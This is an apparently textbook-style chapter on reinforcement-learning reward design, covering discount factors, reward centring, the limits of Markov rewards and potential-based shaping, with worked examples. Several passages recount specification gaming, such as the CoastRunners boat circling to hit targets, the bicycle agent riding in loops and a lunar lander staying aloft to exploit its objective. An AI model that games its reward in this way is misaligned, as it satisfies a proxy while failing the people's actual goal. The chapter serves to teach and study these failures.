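Wan and colleagues also added 100 to every reward. In a task that never ends, this can't change which policy is best, but it lowered performance in 59 of the 60 combinations. This supports the explanation that large values common to all states hide the differences that matter.

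One remedy is reward centring, in which the agent keeps a running estimate of its average reward and subtracts it from each reward before learning. In the machine example, subtracting 6 leaves values of about 2 and −2, whether γ is 0.9 or 0.999. For the walking humanoid, centring removed most of the loss from raising γ to 0.999.

| Algorithm | Change without centring | Change with centring |
|---|---|---|
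| DDPG | −75% | −3% |
| TD3 | −53% | −13% |
| SAC | −68% | −9% |
| PPO | −42% | −7% |

With centring, the algorithms could use a γ of 1, and the humanoid then lost between 1 and 10%. Centring worked less well in some tasks without resets. A four-legged robot still lost up to 66% when γ rose to 0.999, though none of the algorithms had learned that task well to begin with.

The main exception to the pattern was a swimming robot, on which two of the algorithms did about eight times as well with the longer horizon, although from a low starting point. Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic*, found something similar in a standard version of the swimming task. SAC performed poorly with the usual γ of 0.99. It solved the task once they tuned γ carefully, but remained sensitive to the exact value. They ran each setting 30 times, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation.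 A γ that suits one robot can therefore fail on another, even within a familiar set of benchmarks.

The same paper describes a version of SAC that maximises average reward and so needs no γ. On six locomotion tasks, with 20 runs each, it learned faster and performed better at the end than three earlier average-reward algorithms. It also beat ordinary SAC in the environments where the team compared them.

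Even without γ, the designer of a walking task that never ends has to choose the penalty for a fall. Earlier work had subtracted 100 for each reset, while Adamczyk and colleagues tied the penalty to the rewards the agent was earning. They call the best way to set it an open question. When Wan and colleagues raised the penalty from 1 to 100, the humanoid trained with SAC went from about 215 resets in 10,000 steps to about two, and earned almost the same reward from walking.

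Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025), in *EVAL*, tested average-reward learning on two simpler problems. They first trained agents to balance a pole on a cart in episodes of at most 500 steps, then let them continue for up to 100,000. The average-reward agent consistently reached the 100,000-step limit, but the discounted one rarely did. In the second experiment, set in a small grid, a discounted agent spent its time in different places with γ at 0.87 than at 0.93. They used the average-reward solution to estimate where between those values the behavior would change, which could help a designer who still wants to discount.

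*Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2026) studies goals such as returning to certain places repeatedly, forever. They tried 200 combinations of settings for each method on each problem, with ten million steps of training and no resets. Two discounted methods had no successful combination on many of the problems, while the average-reward method had some on every problem.

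Much of the difference came from the lack of resets, so it is weaker evidence against discounting than it appears. Without resets, the discounted methods could leave the agent stuck where it could no longer explore what it needed to learn. When Kazemi and colleagues allowed the discounted methods resets and tuned every method by hand, all three learned optimal policies. On one grid of 1,296 states, the discounted methods took about 3 seconds and the average-reward method took 16. On a small frozen-lake problem, however, the average-reward method was at least ten times as fast.

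### Learning with a shorter horizon than the goal

The walking humanoid also gives a reason to discount. Wan and colleagues scored it by undiscounted reward, and it still did better with the shorter horizon. An agent with limited data can get closer to a long-term goal by aiming at a nearer one.

When rewards are noisy, a discount factor closer to 1 can make it harder to tell which action is better. Suppose every reward includes independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. One action earns 1 more than another on the next step, and afterwards the choice makes no difference. An agent that compares average sampled returns has to detect this difference despite the noise in all the later rewards. The variance of a return is 1/(1 − γ²), which is about 5.3 when the discount factor γ is 0.9 and 500 when it is 0.999. For the difference to be twice its standard error, the agent needs about 42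 sampled returns for each action at 0.9 and about 4,000 at 0.999.

The lower γ does not hurt this agent's performance, because all the important consequences arrive on the next step. The same γ would be a bad choice for the act with the delayed harm. At 0.9 the harm counts for 0.0005, and the agent will not refuse the act however much data it has. Whether a short horizon helps therefore depends on how late the important consequences arrive and how much data the agent has.

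A designer can separate the two questions by using one γ for learning and another for judging the result. Researchers often do this without saying so. Adamczyk and colleagues observe that most algorithms optimise a discounted sum, but their users usually report total or average reward. *Taylor Expansion of Discount Factors* studies the effects of such a mismatch and describes objectives that lie between those defined by the two discount factors.

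The designer can then tune the γ used for learning as freely as the learning rate, provided the test covers the consequences that matter. A 50-step test of the act with the delayed harm would include the gain of 1 but end before the loss of 20, so the agent with γ = 0.97 would score higher than the one with γ = 0.98.

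## Which goals a discounted sum of rewards can express

The discount factor sets how much a late reward counts, but the agent still adds its rewards together. Richard Sutton and the computer scientist Michael Littman proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives over time. If the hypothesis is false for some goal, no reward function can express that goal, however carefully the designer chooses the rewards.

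### What counts as a goal

The hypothesis is trivially true if a goal is just one desired policy. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) gives a suitable reward function, which is +1 when the agent takes the action the policy prescribes and −1 otherwise. This works for any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state. But the designer must already know the right action in every state, so the agent does not need to forecast anything.

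It is also trivially true if the reward may depend on everything that has happened so far. Suppose a designer can give each possible history a utility, a number for how good it is as a whole. Each step's reward can then be the change in utility it brings, as Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) point out in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*. These changes add up to the utility of the whole history, but computing them may require remembering the entire past.

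Research on the hypothesis therefore focuses on Markov rewards, which depend only on the latest state, action and resulting state. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that three kinds of task each include some that no Markov reward can express. The first kind is a set of acceptable policies, each of which must have a higher value from the starting state than every policy outside the set. The second is a ranking of policies, which may leave some pairs unranked. The third is a ranking of trajectories, such as "reach the goal safely within thirty steps, or failing that, reach a halfway point within twenty".

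### Two rooms and two jobs

Their simplest example has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are the two that choose a different action in each state. Suppose the cleaning robot that alternates between two rooms can now tell them apart. It starts in the left room and either sweeps or dusts on each visit. Its owner wants one room swept and the other dusted, and doesn't mind which.

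The designer may choose any four rewards: L(sweep) and L(dust) for the left room, R(sweep) and R(dust) for the right. The robot is in the left room on the first, third and fifth steps, and so on, so a policy that does job i on the left and job j on the right has the value

V(i, j) = [L(i) + γR(j)] / (1 − γ²)

Adding the values of the two acceptable policies gives

V(sweep, dust) + V(dust, sweep) = [L(sweep) + L(dust) + γR(sweep) + γR(dust)] / (1 − γ²)

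The values of the two unacceptable policies, V(sweep, sweep) and V(dust, dust), add up to the same total as those of the two acceptable ones, because both sums contain the same four rewards. If both acceptable policies were better than both unacceptable ones, their total would be larger, so no choice of rewards works. For example, a reward of 1 for sweeping the left room and 1 for dusting the right makes one acceptable policy the best of the four and the other the worst.

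Abel and colleagues show that no Markov reward can express the task, whatever the transitions and γ. If both acceptable policies are optimal and visit both rooms, then both jobs are optimal in each room, so every combination of jobs is optimal too. A Markov reward therefore can't make the right job in one room depend on what the robot does in the other.

The same difficulty arises with "always move in the same direction" on a grid. In a blog post about the work, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021) give the example of going all the way round a block, either clockwise or anticlockwise. Whether a clockwise step is right depends on which way the agent was already going, and you can't tell that from its position.

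To see how common such tasks are, the researchers drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most of them with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets were inexpressible, and the share rose as the acceptable policies became less alike. People don't usually want random sets of policies, so the experiment doesn't measure how often a real goal is inexpressible.

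For any finite environment, a designer can at least check whether some reward expresses the task. An algorithm in the paper finds such a reward or reports that none exists, and its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. But the designer has to know the environment. Some tasks have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both.

### From preferences to rewards

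Another way to describe a goal is as a set of preferences between courses of events, including gambles over them. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern listed four conditions on such preferences:

- Completeness: for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same chance of a third doesn't change which is better.
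- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

Anyone whose preferences satisfy all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms ranks options by the expected value of some utility function. That function assigns one number to a whole course of events, but a reward function has to divide the number among individual steps. Three papers give the further conditions this requires.

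Silviu Pitis, in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, considered preferences between plans. His main extra condition is dynamic consistency, which means that someone's ranking of plans for after an action must be the same before and after they take it. A person who sets an alarm because they prefer to get up at six, and at six prefers to sleep on, breaks the condition. Pitis also assumed that the past doesn't affect preferences, that actions the agent never gets to take don't matter, and that the very distant future matters less and less. He derived a Bellman equation with a discount that can vary with the state and action:

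U(s, a) = r(s, a) + Γ(s, a) E[U(s′)]

Here U(s′) is the utility of carrying on with the plan from the next state.

One example shows why a fixed γ isn't enough. A walker follows a cliff forever on a low, middle or high path, and can jump down one level at a time but never climb. The middle column gives the utility Pitis assigned to each plan. The last column gives each plan's value under the only rewards that match the first five utilities when γ is 0.9.

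| Plan | Utility | Value with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Low path forever | 100 | 100 |
| Middle path, jump down now | 80 | 80 |
| Middle path, wait one step, then jump | 70 | 70 |
| High path, jump down twice now | 70 | 70 |
| High path, wait one step, then jump twice | 60 | 60 |
| Middle path forever | 0 | −20 |
| High path forever | 50 | −30 |

With γ = 0.9, the reward for waiting a step must be 70 − 0.9 × 80 = −2 on the middle path and 60 − 0.9 × 70 = −3 on the high path. Staying forever is then worth −20 on the middle path and −30 on the high one, which reverses the intended order. With any other fixed γ below 1, staying on the middle path forever is still worth exactly 10 more. Using a discount of 0.875 for each step on the middle path and 0.5 on the high one fits all seven utilities.

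The fixed-γ rewards lead to the right optimal policy, and Pitis proved that such a reward exists whenever the preferences meet his conditions. But the formula for that reward contains the utility of acting optimally from each state, so anyone writing it down must already know that utility. The reward may also rank suboptimal policies wrongly, which matters for any agent that falls short of the optimum, as most do in complex environments.

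Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh reached a similar equation from a single extra condition, memorylessness: what has already happened must not change the ranking of possible futures. The owner of the two rooms breaks it, because after the robot sweeps the left room the owner wants dusting next, and after it dusts the left room the owner wants sweeping. Preferences that satisfy the condition give each step a reward r and a positive multiplier m on everything that follows:

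u(step, then future) = r(step) + m(step) × u(future)

A plain sum, in which every multiplier is 1, can express preferences only if the past changes neither their order nor their strength. For example, a stamp collector who has just found a very rare stamp may rank the remaining stamps as before but care half as much which one comes next. These preferences are memoryless, but expressing them requires a multiplier of 0.5 for the step where the collector found the rare stamp.

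Bowling and colleagues stated the exact conditions for the hypothesis to hold with Markov rewards and a discount between 0 and 1 that may vary from step to step. The preferences must satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions and a fifth, temporal γ-indifference. Under this fifth condition, putting a step in front of two futures multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(step), which is the same for every pair of futures. The stamp collector's preferences meet this condition. Those of the owner of the two rooms don't, because no factor of zero or more can reverse a preference. Nor do those of a medical student who cares more about which job comes next after qualifying than before, because they require a factor above 1. Pitis's version would allow such a factor, as long as rewards are still discounted over the long run.

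For an ordinary discounted sum, the factor must also be the same for every step. The walker on the cliff fails this stricter test.

These results depend on how preferences over policies relate to preferences over histories. Bowling and colleagues count one policy as better than another if its histories are always preferable from some point on. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) call this a natural choice but not the only one.

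### Incomparable goods and absolute priorities

A goal can also violate one of the four older conditions. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, note that some philosophers consider values such as happiness and justice incomparable, which conflicts with completeness. A designer who writes a reward must still put such values on a single scale.

Preferences with absolute priorities violate continuity. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) describe a "safety first" preference, in which one outcome is so bad that any chance of it, however small, is worse than every safe alternative. With an ordinary reward, the designer has to give that outcome a finite penalty, so a large enough gain will always justify a small enough risk. Representing this preference takes two numbers. The agent compares policies by the first, which covers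 safety, and uses the second only to break ties. Both still obey a recursive equation much like Bellman's.

Few people would want a car to put safety first in this sense. Every trip carries some risk of a crash, so the car would never drive anywhere.

### Several objectives, risk and possibilities

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) studies three classes of goals that people often have. It requires a reward to rank all policies correctly and keeps γ fixed.

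The first class combines several objectives. Suppose an aid worker has ten parcels to divide between two villages and wants the village that gets less to receive as much as possible, so the best division is five each. Skalse and Abate proved that whenever a Markov reward can express a combination of objectives, a weighted sum of the separate rewards can too. With equal weights, every division of the parcels scores the same, and with unequal weights the best division sends all ten to one village, so no Markov reward can express the aid worker's goal.

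Constraints are also hard to express as a discounted sum of rewards. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent should earn as much as it can while keeping its average safety score at zero or above.

| Option | Average earnings | Average safety score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 1 | −1 |
| C | 0 | 1 |
| Half A, half C | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Half B, half C | 0.5 | 0 |

A is better than B because B violates the constraint. But if each is mixed equally with C, both mixtures satisfy the constraint, and the one containing B yields more reward. Mixing in C therefore reverses the preference, which breaks the independence axiom.

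The second class involves risk. Many people would take a sure 5 over a 50% chance of 11, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. If the choice comes only once, the designer can lower the reward for the larger prize. This doesn't work when gains accumulate. Suppose the benefit of a total is its square root. The first unit is then worth 1 and the second only 0.41, so the worth of a unit depends on how many the agent already has. Skalse and Abate proved that, for γ of at least 0.5, no Markov reward can reproduce any of the standard formulas for risk aversion across all trajectories.

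A varying discount rescues one of those formulas. If G is the undiscounted total, the utility u = 1 − e^(−0.1G) values the sure 5 at 0.39 and the gamble at 0.33. It also splits into steps:

u(r, then rest) = (1 − e^(−0.1r)) + e^(−0.1r) × u(rest)

This is a reward plus a multiplier, the form that memorylessness allows. The square root has no such split.

The third class, which Skalse and Abate call modal, concerns what the agent could do. Their example is the instruction "you should always be able to return to the start state". The agent doesn't have to return, but it must never enter a state from which it can't. In a known environment, the designer can find all such states and penalise them. No single reward does this in every environment, because a locked door or a new staircase changes which states allow a return. The designer therefore has to predict where the agent can go from each state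 in order to write the reward.

### Adding history to the state

A reward function can express what the owner of the two rooms wants if the robot's state includes its previous job. The reward is 1 when the robot switches jobs and 0 when it repeats one. After the first step, both acceptable policies earn 1 per step, and the other two earn nothing.

The aid worker's goal works the same way. The state records how many parcels each village has received, and the agent gets the smaller number as its reward at the end. For risk, the state can include the total so far. Abel and Ho mention recent work that takes this approach to goals such as keeping a total within a given range.

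A larger state slows learning because the agent has more situations to learn about. With ten parcels and two villages, there are only 66 possible records of the deliveries so far, but with 100 parcels and ten villages there are about 47 trillion. Abel and colleagues doubt that rewards based on the full history are a reasonable target for learning. The designer also has to realise which part of the past matters, just as Bellman had to realise that the calendar date matters when machines keep improving.

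The constraint on average safety violates independence even for an agent that remembers everything, because whether an option is allowed depends on averages over possible outcomes, including those that don't occur.

### Replacing the sum

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Reward Aggregation*, leave the state and the rewards alone and change how the agent combines the rewards. A sum is only one of the quantities that a program can compute one step at a time. If r is the next reward and V′ is the result for everything after it, then without discounting

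sum: V = r + V′

maximum: V = max(r, V′)

minimum: V = min(r, V′)

Maximizing the largest reward suits a search for the single most effective drug compound, and maximizing the smallest reward suits choosing a network route, since a route is only as good as its slowest link. Tang and colleagues illustrate the difference with three routes.

| Route | Rewards in order | Sum | Maximum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
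| A | 1, 3, 5 | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| B | 4, 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 0, 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The calculation for route A works backward from the last step, which gives 5 under all three rules. Including the middle step gives 3 + 5 = 8 for the sum, max(3, 5) = 5 for the maximum and min(3, 5) = 3 for the minimum. Including the first step gives 9, 5 and 1. With the same rewards, an agent that maximizes the sum takes route A, one that maximizes the maximum takes C, and one that maximizes the minimum takes B.

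Some other quantities require the program to carry more than one number. To compute an average, it keeps the sum and the number of steps, and divides at the end. Averages also break the principle of optimality, by which the best plan always continues with the best plan for the situation it reaches. A single reward of 10 has a higher average than three rewards of 9. But if the first reward is 0, following it with the three 9s gives a higher overall average than following it with the 10, 6.75 rather than 5.

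Chance causes another problem when the goal is to maximize the highest reward. Suppose a step earns 5 and the next earns 0 or 8 with equal probability. The highest reward will be 5 or 8 with equal probability, so its expected value is 6.5. A program that averages the next reward before taking the maximum compares 5 with 4 and gets 5, so it would wrongly choose a sure 6 instead. With a sum, averaging before or after adding gives the same result, which is why the ordinary Bellman equation can pass back a single expected value. Tang and colleagues pass back the whole distribution of results and average only at the end. They leave open how reliably this converges when the agent is also improving its policy.

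Convergence can fail even in a deterministic environment. If an agent earns a reward of 4 at every step forever, its minimum reward should be 4, but the recursive equation for that minimum, x = min(4, x), holds for every number up to 4. Discounting changes the equation to x = min(4, 0.9x), whose only solution is 0, and the solution would also be 0 for any other positive reward.

In a test on share portfolios, the method directly optimized the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return divided by its volatility. It achieved a ratio of 1.12 on the test period, compared with 0.48 and 0.29 for two earlier methods. Each method was run five times, with standard deviations of about 0.8 to 1.2, so the lead could be partly luck.

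A new way of combining rewards can also have loopholes. Tang and colleagues trained a simulated lunar lander to maximise its discounted sum of rewards minus their variance, which should favour steady flight. Landing and crashing both bring rewards far from the average, so the lander learned to stay in the air until the run ended.

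## Rewarding steps toward a goal

The lunar lander that stayed in the air had found a loophole in a new way of combining rewards. An ordinary sum of rewards can have loopholes too. Designers often create them by adding rewards for progress, which they do because an agent learns slowly when its only reward comes at the end.

In the four-cell corridor, each walk carried the final reward back one cell, so the first cell's estimate stayed at zero until the fourth walk. In a corridor of 100 cells, it would stay at zero until the hundredth. An agent that has to find the goal by chance may need far more attempts. Suppose a task requires choosing correctly between two actions 20 times in a row, and any mistake sends the agent back to the start. An agent that chooses at random succeeds about once in a million attempts, and until then it has no reward to learn from.

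Booth, Knox and colleagues note that a true measure of success is often this sparse, so designers often replace it with a denser reward. Laud and DeJong (2003), in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, explain the faster learning that results by a "reward horizon", which focuses the agent's exploration on a critical part of the problem. Animals may have evolved similar rewards. Marklund and colleagues mention the theory that animals have a built-in desire for food and play because wanting them directly speeds up learning, even though they affect reproduction only indirectly.

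### A bicycle and a boat that went in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, earning reward while it approached the goal and receiving no penalty while it moved away. Some later accounts describe it as circling the goal, but the passage from the original paper that Klassen (2016) quotes in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* describes circles around the starting point.

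Klassen's lecture slides simplify the problem to a road with four places and a goal at the end. Each step between neighbouring places costs 1 in either direction, and the final step to the goal earns 100, so riding straight there earns 97. If the designer adds 3 for every step forward between places, riding straight to the goal earns 106, but a step forward and a step back together earn 2 − 1 = 1. Without discounting, the agent can repeat those two steps forever and collect an unlimited total.

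The boat comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei. They trained an agent on CoastRunners, a racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress around the course. They assumed the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored 20% higher on average than human players.

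Randløv and Alstrøm chose their own reward, whereas the boat's points came with the game. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) still treats the points as a shaping reward, because they encourage hitting targets, which usually goes along with racing well. Hitting targets on the way is harmless for a person who wants to finish, but it becomes a problem when an agent can hit the same ones again.

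One way to prevent this is to reward each piece of progress only once. *Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map* (2018) describes an agent that earned a reward for coming within 100 metres of its destination. It also earned early rewards from 200 metres away, which rose from zero to the full amount at 100 metres. The agent could earn these only once per location, and only while it was getting closer, to keep it from collecting them repeatedly near the destination.

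Even so, a longer route could earn more by passing through more locations. If a route passes locations at 180, 150 and 120 metres, its early rewards add up to 1.5 times the reward for arriving. Adding a location at 135 metres raises the total to 2.15 times. Rewarding each location only once also makes the reward depend on where the agent has already been, so the state has to record the visited locations for the reward to be Markov.

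### Paying for changes in potential

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to reward progress without changing which policies are optimal. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which works like height on a map. Each step from s to s′ then earns its usual reward plus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

A step to a place with higher potential earns a bonus, and a step back takes the bonus away. On Klassen's road, the four places have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, with 9 at the goal. With γ = 1, a step forward between places still earns −1 + 3 = 2, but a step back earns −1 − 3 = −4. The two steps add up to −2, as they did before the designer added any bonuses.

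The additions cancel in this way along any path. Over n steps from s₀ to sₙ, with the usual discounting, they come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

Each potential between the first and the last appears twice, with opposite signs. If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero as the path continues, which leaves −Φ(s₀). The agent is already in s₀, so it can't affect this amount. For every policy π, the new values are therefore

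V^π_new(s) = V^π(s) − Φ(s)

Q^π_new(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − Φ(s)

The same number is subtracted from the value of every action in a state, so the advantages and the optimal policies stay the same. Klassen points out that near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal.

Without discounting, the added rewards around a loop sum to zero. With discounting, a single loop may add a small amount, but the agent gains nothing overall by looping. Suppose a state has a potential of −10 and γ is 0.9. Standing still adds 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1 per step, for a discounted total of 10 if the agent stays forever. An agent that leaves at once for an end state with a potential of 0 gets the same 10 in one step.

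The designer can choose any potential function without changing which policy is best. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of change to the rewards, apart from multiplying them all by a positive number or adding a constant, may make a suboptimal policy look best in some environment. A different bonus might work on a particular road, but the designer has to know something about that road to be sure.

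A natural potential is a rough estimate of value. In one of the grid worlds in Klassen's slides, every step earns a reward of −1, and each attempted move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise. An agent heading for the goal therefore gets roughly 0.8 squares closer per step, so the potential is minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, or −10 at a distance of eight squares.

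Another grid requires the agent to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. If n is the number of flags collected and t is an estimate of the steps needed to reach the goal directly, the potential is

Φ = −t × (5 − n − 0.5)/5

When t is 40, the potential is −36 before the first flag and −28 after it, so collecting the flag earns a bonus of 8. The state records which flags have been collected, so the agent cannot earn the same bonus twice. A designer could likewise record the boat's progress around the course, so that hitting a target that reappeared in the lagoon would earn no further bonus.

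### Shaping as a first guess at value

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that a Q-learning agent gets the same benefit if the designer adds Φ(s) to its initial estimates and leaves the rewards alone. Suppose one agent starts with estimates of zero and receives the shaping rewards, while another starts with estimates equal to the potentials and receives none. With γ at 0.9, both step from a state with a potential of 0.5 to one with a potential of 1, and the ordinary reward is 0. The first agent's TD error is

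0 + (0.9 × 1 − 0.5) + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0.4

The second agent's error is

0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.5 = 0.4

Given the same experience, the two agents make the same corrections throughout learning. Their estimates always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. Any rule that chooses actions by the differences between an agent's estimates for different actions, as the usual exploration rules do, therefore works the same way for both agents.

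Potential-based shaping is therefore another way to follow the advice about chess pieces and put prior knowledge into the initial value function. If the potential is wrong, the agent starts with wrong value estimates, but it corrects them as it learns from experience.

Wiewiora notes that if the initial estimates are below the optimal values, an agent may need time that grows exponentially with the number of states and actions before it first finds the goal. In a deterministic environment, the time stays polynomial if the estimates start too high, because each action the agent tries turns out worse than estimated and it moves on to others. A potential that makes a state look worse than it is can therefore leave the agent searching for much longer.

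For problems small enough to store the values in a table, Wiewiora recommends setting the initial value estimates instead of shaping the reward. Shaping may still help when states are continuous, because it can use any function of the state, including one that the agent's own representation cannot express.

### When the potential is the optimal value

The best forecast a designer could supply is V* itself. With Φ = V*, the average reward for taking action a in state s becomes

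r(s, a) + γE[V*(s′)] − V*(s) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s) = A*(s, a)

The shaped reward is the optimal advantage. In the machine example with γ at 0.9, a good machine is worth 60 and a worn one 20, so the shaped rewards are

service: 6 + 0.9 × 60 − 60 = 0

run: 10 + 0.9 × 20 − 60 = −32

Servicing now has the higher immediate reward, so an agent that looks only one step ahead will choose it. The reward for each step also equals the TD error that the step would produce if the agent's estimates were already correct.

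No later reward can improve on zero, so the optimal value of every state is zero and the agent has very little left to learn. But the designer has to know V* to write this reward, so someone must have already solved the problem.

In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) compared how quickly Q-learning learned with three different rewards in 100 small grid worlds. It was fastest with the exact advantage, slower with a learned estimate of the advantage, and slowest with the true reward.

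Errors in an approximate potential Φ cancel, because the designer adds Φ for a state when the agent enters it and subtracts it when the agent leaves, but errors in a direct estimate of the advantage can add up. Suppose the estimates in some state are 0.3 for going on to the goal and 0.1 for waiting, when the true advantages are 0 and −1. An agent that picks the action with the highest estimate still goes on to the goal, but one that treats the estimates as rewards and adds them up without discounting waits forever, because its total grows by 0.1 a step without limit.

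Knox and colleagues compared these two kinds of agent in 1,080 runs. If the estimates around some loop added up to a positive number, the agent that summed them had an incentive to keep looping and never finish. If every loop's total was negative, it had an incentive to finish even when it shouldn't. The two agents performed differently in 75 runs, and in 73 of those the sign of the highest loop total correctly predicted which agent did better. Lowering the estimates so that the best action in each state scored exactly zero removed the difference.

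### What the guarantee assumes

The shaping must use the same γ as the agent. A designer who forgets γ and pays Φ(s′) − Φ(s) is in effect paying

[γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

The part in brackets is harmless. The rest rewards the agent for being in a state with a high potential. With γ at 0.99, this reward is only 1% of the potential per step, but if the agent stays in that state forever, the discounted total equals the whole potential.

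When an episode ends after n steps, the sum of the shaping rewards includes the term γⁿΦ(sₙ), so an agent earns more by ending where the potential is high. This does no harm on Klassen's road, because every ride ends at the goal. If the bicycle could also fall over and end the episode, the agent would get a larger bonus for falling near the goal than at the start. Setting the potential to zero at every end state prevents this. Without discounting, the proof also assumes that every policy eventually reaches an end state.

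Researchers often ignore these conditions. In the audit of driving rewards, none of the closely studied papers that used shaping explicitly separated it from the true reward, so readers can't easily check whether the added rewards cancel out.

Some designers reward the potential itself. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a paper on robot locomotion, calls this direct reward shaping. For example, a robot that should walk at a certain speed receives Φ at every step, based on how closely it matches that speed, whereas potential-based shaping rewards only an improvement. Rewarding the match at every step is correct if matching the speed is the designer's ultimate goal. If it is only a means to another goal, the agent may have a reason to keep matching the speed and never pursue that goal.

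### Treating means as ends

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (AAAI 2026) asked how much harm this mistake can do. They judge policies by average reward, so V* here comes from the average-reward form of the Bellman equation, which subtracts the best average reward, r*, from the reward at each step.

A proxy r̂ conflates reward and value if

c r̂ + k = (1 − β)r + βV*

for some positive c, some constant k and some β above 0 and up to 1. The number β is the degree of conflation. At 1, the proxy ranks policies as if value were the reward, and near 0 it is almost the true reward. The constants c and k are there because multiplying every reward by a positive number, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change which policy has the highest average. The definition also requires that V* is not just a rescaled version of r.

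Their example has three states and two actions.

| State | True reward | If the agent moves | If the agent stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | Intermediate state with probability ε, otherwise no change | Common state |
| Intermediate state | −1 | Terminal goal | Intermediate state |
| Terminal goal | M | Common state | Common state |

A day of fishing has the same structure. Waiting for a bite takes no effort, reeling in a fish is tiring, and landing it is the goal of the trip. The angler then waits for the next bite.

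Let ε be 0.01 and M be 20. An agent that always moves spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, then one in the intermediate state and one at the goal. It earns 20 − 1 = 19 in 102 steps, which gives the best possible average:

r* = ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε) = 0.19/1.02 ≈ 0.19

The designer sees that the intermediate state leads to the goal, so they give it a proxy reward of 1 instead of −1 and leave the other rewards unchanged. Always moving earns a total proxy reward of 21 in 102 steps, or about 0.21 per step, while staying in the intermediate state earns 1 per step. The best policy for the proxy is therefore to go to the intermediate state and stay there. Its average true reward is −1 per step, the lowest any policy can get.

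The terminal goal still has by far the largest reward, but reaching it starts another long wait. Any proxy reward above about 0.2 for the intermediate state keeps the agent there. If ε is 1/15, as in the paper's illustration, the wait is shorter and the threshold rises to 1.25. A proxy reward of 1 is then harmless, because always moving earns 21 in 17 steps, or about 1.24 per step, while staying earns 1.

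Theorem 1 in the paper applies to any minimum degree of conflation, however small. If M is large enough and ε small enough for that minimum, every policy that maximises the average of a proxy conflated to at least that degree has a true average of −1.

This is because the intermediate state is one step from the goal, so its value is nearly M higher than the common state's. A proxy of degree β gives an agent that stays in the intermediate state roughly βM − 1 per step, measured against the common state, while an agent that keeps moving gets roughly εM per step. For any fixed β, staying is better when ε is small enough and M is large enough. The table shows the exact β above which staying is better.

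| ε | M | Best true average | β above which the agent stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/15 | 20 | 1.12 | 0.126 |
| 0.01 | 20 | 0.19 | 0.061 |
| 0.001 | 20 | 0.02 | 0.051 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.002 |

The proxy reward of 1 in the worked example corresponds to a β of about 0.10. If the goal becomes rarer while M stays at 20, the threshold for β never falls below 0.05, because a smaller β would not offset the true reward of −1 in the intermediate state. If the prize is also larger, a β of 0.002 is enough.

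One might expect conflation to be fairly harmless, because it rewards the agent for being in states that people have good reason to value. The example refutes this as a general rule. Marklund and colleagues identify two properties of an environment that make the failure severe:

- Some states have a high reward, but the agent cannot visit them often.
- Some states have a high value and the agent can visit them often, but their reward is well below average.

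The machine with a mechanic has neither property, and treating value as reward does little harm there. With γ at 0.9, a good machine has a value of about 62.1 and a worn one 57.9. Suppose the designer adds the value of the state the agent reaches to its usual reward. Servicing then earns 68.1 per step, while alternating between running and repairing earns an average of 66. The agent therefore services the machine even though running it is better, but this lowers the true value of a good machine only from 62.1 to 60.

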